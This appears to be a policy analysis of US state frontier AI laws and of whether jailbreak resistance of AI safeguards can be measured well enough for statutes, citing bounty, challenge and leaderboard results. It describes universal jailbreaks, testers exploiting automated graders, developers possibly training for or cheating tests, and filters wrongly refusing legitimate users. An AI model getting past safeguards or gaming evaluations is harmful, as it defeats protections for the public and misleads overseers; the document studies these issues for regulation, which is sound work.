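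The ban sets a target for residual harm but doesn't put a number on it, while the reasonable care standard is closer to a process rule. A developer that tested well but missed one jailbreak could have argued that it met both.

SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk. The comparison with other developers would have made Alder's 300 hours evidence against Birch, whereas under SB 53 they can count only against Alder.

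The bill also required a developer to state its protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise such as "We aim to test thoroughly" would have been too vague to comply. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set its main fines at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. A developer that spent $500 million on that computing power could have faced a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation. Those fines required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a violation that involved neither, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an order, for example to stop a release.

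The original version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, similarly required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

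The original RAISE Act also set conditions for holding a developer responsible for harm inflicted by someone else, which is what misuse usually involves. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Birch would have struggled to argue that the last condition wasn't met, since Alder was selling a better-protected model. It might have had a stronger argument on "probable consequence", because even a model with poor safeguards doesn't make a biological attack probable.

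Legislators passed this version in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how she signed on condition that lawmakers amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which closely followed SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonable risk and the duty to have appropriate safeguards.

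The amendment also narrowed what developers have to report. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required them to report a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The student's universal jailbreak would arguably have qualified, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has that category. Cutting it from a transparency law seems odd, because reports of serious jailbreaks would help a state learn how often safeguards fail.

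### What New York and Illinois add to California's model

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and lists nearly the same ten subjects for the framework. Illinois uses the same two thresholds in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois details come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

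| Law | Status | Rule on safeguards | Deadline for incident reports | Yearly outside audit | Highest main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | Yes | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Amended March 2026 | Appropriate safeguards, and no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
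| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Follow your own framework | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Follow your own framework | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Follow your own framework | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |

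New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which would make it riskier to publish only generalities. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act. The office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more.

That office could matter a good deal for misuse safeguards. It could perhaps require Alder and Birch to publish their safeguard tests in the same format, or to report universal jailbreaks. It would have a much weaker legal basis for setting a minimum of 300 hours, because the act has no robustness requirement for such a rule to implement.

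New York's act is also weaker because it has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Any protection for the engineer at Alder would have to come from outside the act.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of these models and must have no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the framework requirements or materially deviated from them. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

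An audit makes it harder for Alder to hide what it did, but it does little about Birch. The auditor would find that Alder released its model without completing the test it had promised, and that Birch ran its ten hours and held its management meeting. Birch might well get the cleaner report, and a customer who read only the two summaries could conclude that Birch was the safer company.

Victims of an attack couldn't sue either company under the New York or Illinois act, because both expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's act has no such clause, according to a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though it too leaves the civil penalty to the Attorney General.

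### Federal law could change all of this

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. President Trump has tried to move AI regulation away from the states. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reported that he issued an executive order to that end little more than a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

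Congress could override the states and has proposals to consider, including a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper (2026) described in July. Under the draft, the federal government would license and supervise independent organisations, and large developers would hire these organisations as auditors. This would extend something like Illinois's audits to the whole country. Whether it would help with Birch depends on what the auditors check. If they compare each developer with its own framework, developers across the country could still pass by making weak promises.

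California also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with equivalent federal rules that the state has designated, and Illinois extends this option to risk mitigation and audits.

### Why start with transparency?

The best argument for California's approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a version of this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. How to identify and measure the risks of the most advanced AI is still uncertain and disputed, and they suggest that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce that uncertainty by helping policymakers and the public understand the risks. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, so the paper supports gathering evidence first rather than SB 53 in particular.

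Under SB 1047, a judge deciding whether Birch took reasonable care would want to know what careful developers normally do. Medicine and construction have long-standing practices the judge could look at, but for attacks on AI safeguards, there might be only a handful of companies that use different tests and have changed them since last year. The judge could end up setting the standard after an accident, with two paid experts disagreeing about whether five hours was bad. Published frameworks would at least give a later legislature or court something to compare.

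Having to publish also puts some pressure on developers. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 makes the documents compulsory and penalizes firms that misdescribe them. If Birch has to put "ten hours, by our own staff" on its website, journalists and rival companies can ask why Alder does 300 hours.

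It is also cheap, so a government that turned out to be wrong about the risk would have wasted little money. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can reuse documents they already produce. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

The first of these arguments is stronger than the second. Public scrutiny works best when readers can compare companies and punish the worse ones. SB 53 sets no common format for the summaries, so outsiders would have the same trouble comparing them as the AI Office has. Developers can also redact details of their safeguards, for good security reasons. Customers have less reason to care about weak safeguards than about bad brakes in a car. A company that buys Birch's chatbot to answer emails is unlikely to be the victim of a biological attack,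 and it may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

### A federal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, thinks the state laws were a necessary step but objects that they don't guarantee that a developer's framework is adequate. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that if companies may define safety for themselves, "there are no standards", and developers can revise their commitments at will.

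Its proposal keeps the published frameworks but has a federal regulator set minimum standards for them. The rules would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. For each of five risk areas, including biological weapons and offensive cyber capability, a developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why its tests are sufficient. It would also have to state which model behaviour or test results would require it to act, and when it would notify the government.

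ARI separates two checks. The first is whether the developer follows its framework. Government examiners would do this check initially, and accredited private firms might help later. The second is whether the framework meets the federal minimum, which ARI would never let a private firm decide. Birch passes the first check but would fail the second if the minimum for a model like its own were, say, 100 hours of outside testing.

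With a minimum set by the regulator, a developer could no longer reduce its legal risk by promising almost nothing. But Alder would still take on extra risk by promising 300 hours where the regulator required 100. To address this, ARI proposes that the regulator review the minimum regularly, draw on what developers have published and shown to be feasible, and never accept a lower margin of safety than before. The regulator could therefore require Birch to adopt Alder's good practice a few years later. Alder might welcome that as a burden on a rival, or it might keep its best tests secret to avoid having to run them forever.

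The plan would place heavy demands on the regulator. If the regulator disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would have the developer halt development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. That is reasonable if the regulator has a sound test and Birch has failed it. But if the two sides are arguing about which test to use, a company could lose months of sales over a disagreement that no one knows how to resolve. The rule against lowering the margin has a similar weakness. ARI would allow technical standards to relax as safety science improves, but the regulator would have to show that a new test protects people as well as the old one.

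ARI doesn't propose a level of jailbreak resistance. The regulator would have to choose one, or decide that the minimum should cover only how developers test. To set a level, it would need a reliable way to compare Alder's 250 hours with Birch's five.

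## Can resistance to jailbreaks be measured well enough to put a number in law?

Testers can tell a safeguard that breaks in ten minutes from one that takes an expert a working day to break, but not reliably whether a safeguard should score 250 hours or 300, the difference that put Alder in breach of its own framework. A number in law could therefore be used to identify very weak safeguards, but only if the law also specified who attacks, with what resources and for how long.

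### What a success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the cheapest measure, because a tester can run the same set of hostile requests on each new version overnight.

Suppose a tester makes 3,000 jailbreak attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

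If a law allowed 1 success in 1,000 jailbreak attempts, a user who made 1,000 attempts against a model at that limit would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance down to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000, and a tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

Luck also affects which models pass. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 jailbreak attempts and fails any model that gives help more than once. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail about 26% of the time, and a model with twice that rate would pass about 41% of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors, and automated attempts cost little to run.

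More attempts help less if they aren't independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, so his 500th attempt is usually better than his first. The tester's attempts are related too. If the 3,000 attempts are 30 methods with 100 wordings each, and the wordings of a method tend to fail together, the tester has effectively tried about 30 things. From the same formula, the tester can then conclude only that no more than about 10% of such methods work.

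The success rate is even less informative when people share jailbreaks. If the rate is 0.1% and 1,000 people each make one independent attempt, about one of them gets help. But if one of them posts a universal jailbreak and the other 999 copy it, nearly all of them get help.

The measured success rate also depends on which requests are tested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, reports tests of Claude models that had refusal training but no filter. The success rate was about 14% on a random sample of requests written by human testers and 86% on a set of machine-generated attacks. The researchers had kept only the machine-generated attacks that worked on a model with no safety training. They had not screened the human requests in this way, and even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%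 of them, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filter. A developer that picks its own test set can therefore honestly report very different success rates.

### Counting the hours

A second measure is the time experts need to find a first universal jailbreak. It accounts better for adaptation because the experts change their approach as they go.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, but the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a law that allowed no universal jailbreaks would have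 banned them all. A workable target would have to set a minimum time or cost for breaking a safeguard.

The target would also have to specify the field of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers put most of their effort into a few fields, so readers can infer little about the others from a model's best figure.

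The seven-hour figure comes from a single break, so it is very imprecise. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, the true average could be anywhere from about 2 hours to nearly 280, at 95% confidence. If ten independent teams averaged seven hours, the range would narrow to roughly 4 to 15 hours. That would be enough to rule out an average of ten minutes, but not to decide whether a developer had met a ten-hour target.

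The hours also belong to experts, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

### Three tests of one kind of filter

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first test was a bug bounty that offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To qualify, the jailbreak had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

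Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported the outcome in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post it updated as the challenge went on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor that needs less compute, again with eight questions.

| Test | Estimated effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
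| Closed bounty | 183 active testers, 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge | 339 participants, 3,700 hours | Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak |
| Successor, 2026 | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, one serious partial break |

Luck alone could explain the difference between the bounty and public challenge results. The bounty's zero breaks in 4,720 hours are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one break every 1,570 hours, and the public challenge produced one break in about 3,700 hours.

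The tests were also designed differently. In the challenge, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, so they could quickly learn what worked. Bounty testers mostly got one retry after feedback. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged during the challenge, whereas in ordinary use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as it found them. The filter held for five days, and the four successful participants got through on the sixth and seventh. If a law required safeguards to survive a public challenge, this filter would have passed a five-day challenge but failed a seven-day one.

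Even the number of hours is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs and testers' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. If a statute required 4,000 hours of testing, nobody could be sure the bounty had met that requirement.

The successor may well be stronger than the older type of filter, but the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't establish this alone. They count a serious break when one attack gets adequate answers to more than five of the eight questions. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the new filter, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older type. At the older filter's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such breaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

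In the bounty for an intermediate version, too, no one found a jailbreak that made the model answer all the questions in similar detail to an unprotected model. Experts outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Published defences have often failed when stronger testers attacked them.

### Bad answers and wrongful refusals

A jailbreak can succeed and still produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two kinds of attack affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74% correctly without an attack, 32% with one kind and 49% with the other. A simple success rate would not distinguish a detailed, correct answer from a confused one.

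This matters for weapons because an attacker needs many steps to go right. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model in which he has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If he needed detailed answers for ten steps, he would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. They stress that the model is illustrative, and it probably overstates how well the safeguard works, because an attacker who gets six answers from one AI model could look for the other four in a textbook or ask another AI model.

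Somebody also has to judge the model's answers. In the bounty, many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated grading rather than getting past the filter with openly harmful requests. In the public challenge, Anthropic found that its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions. These errors are tolerable in research, but a company facing a large fine would contest them. A legal test would need human specialists to review at least the results that decide whether a model passes. Even then, the UK AI Security Institute warns, getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

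The last measure is how often a safeguard wrongly refuses ordinary users. The filter in Anthropic's bounty would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on its chatbot, too many for any company to sell the product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks. The many hours of testing in the bounty and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. The 2026 successor is better evidence because human testers attacked it for 1,736 hours and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

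A low average refusal rate can still hide a serious burden on a small group. Suppose 1 request in 200 is about biology and all the refusals fall on those requests. An overall rate of 0.05% would mean the filter refuses one biology request in ten. A law should measure wrongful refusals among people with legitimate reasons to ask about the restricted field. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats safety and usefulness as a joint problem for this reason. The knowledge that helps a graduate student fix a failed lab procedure can also help someone misuse biology.

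### Scores for the newest models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran the same attacks against four developers' leading models in July 2026. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known components, and experts assembled 500. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and counts an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field.

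| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The first two models clearly had weaker safeguards against these attacks. The absolute numbers are less reliable. Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal on Grok 4.5 from about 6% to 77%, so its score depends heavily on the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also warns that the dollar figures reflect the work of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools, not a market price.

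The test left out attacks that repeatedly adapt to the model's responses, and the results for GPT-5.5 show why that matters. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the model, but the UK AI Security Institute had earlier developed one for cyber misuse in only six hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Those updates might explain why the later test found no universal jailbreak, and so might FAR.AI's narrower set of attacks. The institute couldn't determine whether the updates worked, because a configuration problem kept it from verifying the final version.

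Developers' own figures are harder still to interpret. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed to refuse 41% of those requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Both results can be accurate, because OpenAI's figure seems to cover the model's own refusals rather than the whole system with its filters, and a request can get past a refusal without being part of a universal jailbreak.

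OpenAI says in the Astra system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that it retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks. Retesting is sensible, but it mainly shows that old faults haven't returned. OpenAI also says that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. A regulator should want that improvement, if it is real, but can't compare Astra with Claude or Gemini until somebody gives all three the same test.

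### What the law would have to specify

A regulator that wanted a number could write a rule like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

> Five independent teams shall each attack the model for 100 hours. Each team shall include a biologist and a person experienced in attacking AI models, and shall have an ordinary paid account and $20,000 for computing. The regulator shall supply ten secret questions. The model passes if no more than one team finds a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to eight of them, and if the model refuses no more than 2% of legitimate biology questions. The pass expires after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

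The rule specifies the attacker's skill, budget and access. Without those details, a developer could meet a 100-hour target by hiring unskilled testers. Results also differ between testers with ordinary accounts and testers who have special access with account monitoring switched off, so the rule has to state which kind of access outside testers get.

The test has to be secret because developers fix the attacks they know about. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks rather than copying them, since they expected companies to have patched the popular ones. Secrecy is hard to preserve because the test questions normally pass through the developer's servers. The regulator would have to replace the questions after each test or stop the developer from recording them. The EU is already paying for some of the necessary expertise. SecureBio says the FAR.AI-led consortium advising the AI Office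 will work for three years on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A lenient pass mark risks passing weak safeguards, while a strict one risks failing strong ones. Suppose a model passes if no more than one of the five teams breaks its safeguards. If each team had a 10% chance of success, the model would pass about 92% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, it would still pass about 19% of the time. Allowing no breaks would cut the weaker model's pass rate to 3%, but the stronger model would fail 41% of the time. More teams would help, though few people have both kinds of expertise.

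Regulators can't derive the right threshold from statistics, because nobody knows whether a safeguard that takes 100 hours to break would deter a real attacker, or how much difference it would make to require 100 hours rather than 50. A regulator could base the threshold on what the better developers already achieve, but it would then reflect good practice rather than safety.

The pass needs an expiry date because attackers and defenders keep improving and developers keep changing their products. GPT-5.5's safeguards changed soon after its testers finished. But if every small update cancelled the pass, developers might delay urgent fixes to avoid another test. A better rule would let them make a fix at once and test the new version afterwards.

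GovAI's June 2026 proposal supplies part of what such a rule needs. It sketches "safeguard levels", its nearest equivalent to a fixed attacker, which would combine several results to judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. One level could correspond to the lone biology graduate and a higher one to a well-funded group. The sketch would still need to specify budgets and access conditions before a laboratory could run the same test twice.

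The shared benchmarks GovAI wants could easily become public, so a regulator that adopted the idea would have to keep some of the questions secret.

GovAI recommends that developers specify how their safeguard requirements get stricter as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier. This is more sensible than a single pass mark for every model, but the regulator would still have to choose the numbers, and GovAI presents its framework as preliminary. GovAI also recommends that companies report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge, which comes close to an expiry date. The law could add a deadline for reassessment in case nobody looks for new findings.

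GovAI also points out that today's evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and omit some other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. The invented rule has the same fault, so it could fail a model whose account monitoring would have stopped all five teams on the first day. GovAI's proposal is therefore a good basis for collecting comparable results, but a regulator would need some of those results before it could defend a pass mark.

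### Is a number worth having?

A number would make it much easier to act against a developer like Birch. If the law required 100 hours, the regulator wouldn't have to argue about what "adequate" means. Birch would also know before release that it had to improve its safeguards, and its engineers could use the rule to persuade a manager who wanted to launch before then.

It would also help with the weakest models, which may pose much of the danger. An attacker can try several chatbots, and gains nothing by persisting with one that costs $14,000 to break if another costs $58.

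Officials could use an agreed test too. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that government officials improvised when Anthropic released Claude Fable amid fears that people could get around its safeguards, and conveyed their concerns informally. A standard test would have given Anthropic and the officials the same evidence to discuss, though it wouldn't have ended the disagreement.

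A low minimum is the number closest to being ready for law. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks can reliably get dangerous help from a model. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several companies already use, but they also say that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. FAR.AI would probably gain work and influence if governments adopted its standard, but the hundredfold differences it found would be hard to attribute to a quirk of its method. A law could ban releases that fall below a minimum like this without having to decide whether 250 hours is enough.

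Critics fairly object that developers will train for the test. Some might cheat, as carmakers did on emissions tests. A company could also follow the rules but concentrate on the fields that the regulator measures. Progress can be uneven even without a legal target. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields. Secret questions and human attackers make it harder to train for the test, and the regulator could pick some fields at random. But these measures make results from different years harder to compare.

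Robustness targets go out of date quickly, which is a more serious problem when the number is in a statute than when an agency can revise it. When jailbreaks normally took ten minutes, a legal minimum of one hour would have looked ambitious, but six months later one leading system took more than seven hours to jailbreak. An outdated number can do harm, because a developer that would have aimed for 500 hours may stop at the legal minimum of 100. Regular revision helps, as does a separate duty to manage the risk that remains after a model has passed, but neither helps much if the agency lacks the staff to revise the rules.

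A strict target could also push developers to refuse too much, and the natural remedy is to limit wrongful refusals too. If no model could meet both limits, the regulator would have to keep a useful model off the market or accept a weaker safeguard. Anthropic's filters went from refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic to 0.05% in roughly a year, so engineering can ease that conflict quickly. But those averages cover all the chatbot's users, and a regulator would need separate figures for biologists to tell how much of the conflict remains.

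## Should the law target the safeguard or the harm that remains?

A model can keep the same safeguard score and still become more dangerous, because the harm also depends on how many people try to misuse it and how much it helps those who get past the safeguard. A limit on the remaining harm would account for all of this, but for biological weapons, nobody can yet estimate that harm closely enough to tell whether a developer meets the limit. A law would do better to set a minimum safeguard score, raise it as models become more useful to attackers, and require developers to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

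### From a bypass to an attack

A simple formula links the safeguard to the harm:

> expected extra harm per year = serious attempts × chance of bypass × added chance of success × severity

Serious attempts are the attacks in a year that people put real work into and try to use the model for. The chance of bypass is the share of those attempts in which the attacker gets past the safeguards. The added chance of success is how much the model's help then raises the attacker's odds of carrying out the attack. Severity is the average damage from a successful attack, in deaths or money.

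Suppose there are 200 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of bypassing the safeguard, and the model's help raises the chance of a successful attack by 0.5 percentage points. The model then adds an average of 200 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. Halving the bypass rate to 5% halves this to 0.05 a year. But if the next version of the model is twice as useful to attackers, the number returns to 0.1, even though the safeguard is twice as good.

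To keep the figure at 0.1, the bypass rate has to fall as fast as the model's usefulness rises:

| Added chance of success | Highest bypass rate that keeps extra attacks at 0.1 a year |
|---|---|
| 0.25 percentage points | 20% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 10% |
| 1 percentage point | 5% |
| 5 percentage points | 1% |

The formula also shows why the speed of repairs matters. If a universal jailbreak becomes public and lets every attacker through for one month, and 10% get through in the other eleven, the average for the year is 17.5% and the expected number of extra attacks is 0.175. If the developer takes six months to fix it, the expected number rises to 0.55. A laboratory test before release would give the same result in both cases.

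Averages can be misleading here because the attackers who are best at getting past safeguards may not be the ones who need help. Suppose half of the 200 attackers are experts who get through 20% of the time but learn nothing new, and the other half are novices who would gain a percentage point but never get through. The average bypass rate is still 10% and the average gain is still 0.5 points, but the model causes no extra attacks. If the novices were the ones who got through 20% of the time, the model would cause 0.2 extra attacks a year.

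### How older industries limit risk

Some regulators set limits on the risk that remains. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. Below about 1 in a million, it usually asks for no further action. Between those levels, a company has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so it can turn down a safety measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

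A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure. If each of two independent pumps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Manufacturers know the failure rates of their parts from long use, and investigators study the accidents that happen.

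That calculation assumes the pumps fail independently, but a model's refusals and filter don't fail independently when an attacker is looking for a request that gets past both. There are also no records of attempted biological attacks comparable to the airlines' maintenance records.

The British test of reasonable practicability is less sensitive to poor data than a fixed limit. It requires a safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and would cut the expected number of attacks from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, and each attack would do $100 million of damage. The filter would prevent an expected $5 million of damage a year, so the developer has to add it. If the true number of attempts is only a tenth of the estimate, the filter would prevent $500,000 of damage a year and cost four times that. A lawyer could argue about whether that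 is grossly disproportionate, so the tenfold error turns a clear case into an arguable one. Under a fixed limit of 0.05 attacks a year, the same error would determine whether the developer needed the filter.

AI developers mostly haven't put numbers on the risk they accept. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but many of these don't explicitly link a model's capabilities to real-world effects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that each framework define the maximum risk the company will accept and include a safety margin in its thresholds. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, invites companies that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably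 low to quantify that belief so that others can criticise it.

A company that accepted the invitation would take on legal risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. If OpenAI stated a maximum level of risk in that document to satisfy European officials, California could penalize it for exceeding that level.

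### A trial with nine successes

The added chance of success is the part of the formula that is easiest to study by experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help rather than how well their safeguards worked.

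Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

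The researchers later added an analysis pooling all five tasks, which gives a best estimate of 1.42 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks. The AI therefore probably helped modestly, even though the main result doesn't show it.

To use that estimate in the formula, a regulator would also need to know how often attackers succeed without AI. If an unaided attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of success, multiplying it by 1.42 adds 0.42 percentage points. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the same multiplier adds 0.0042 points, a hundredth as much.

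The trial could also overestimate or underestimate what real attackers could do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Someone planning an attack might be more persistent. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at the steps that went wrong in the trial, such as choosing the right genetic sequences. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association, though it had no authority over the design.

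Expert judgment is the usual substitute for missing data. Biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only about 5% of the AI group did. The predicted ratio between the groups, a little over two, could still be right because it falls within the trial's confidence interval. But the formula depends on the actual rates, and the experts' prediction for the AI group was about five times too high.

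Estimates of the number of attempts are probably worse. Intelligence services may know of some plots, but they don't publish a count and can't count the ones they miss. Past biological attacks are too few and too different to give a good estimate of average severity.

These errors multiply. Suppose the best estimate is 0.05 extra attacks a year, and each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the result could still be about nine times too high or too low. The true number of attacks, assuming average severity, would then be between 0.006 and 0.45 a year. A legal limit of 0.1 would fall inside that range, so neither the developer nor the regulator could show whether the model met it.

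A harm target could work better for common crimes such as fraud, where a regulator would have thousands of cases a year to count. But it would be hard to work out which model, if any, the criminal used in each case.

### Arguing that the model is safe enough

In a safety case, a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants and railways already need safety cases. Safety cases could connect the two targets because the developer has to explain how the safeguard's test results show that the remaining harm stays within a limit. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the conclusion must be about the outcome, so a developer that shows only that it used the best available tests hasn't made a safety case.

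*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets out two main arguments a developer can make about misuse: that the model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help or, if it is, that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. A developer could use either argument to meet a target for the harm that remains, whereas a safeguard target applied to every model would require strong filters even on a model that can't give dangerous help.

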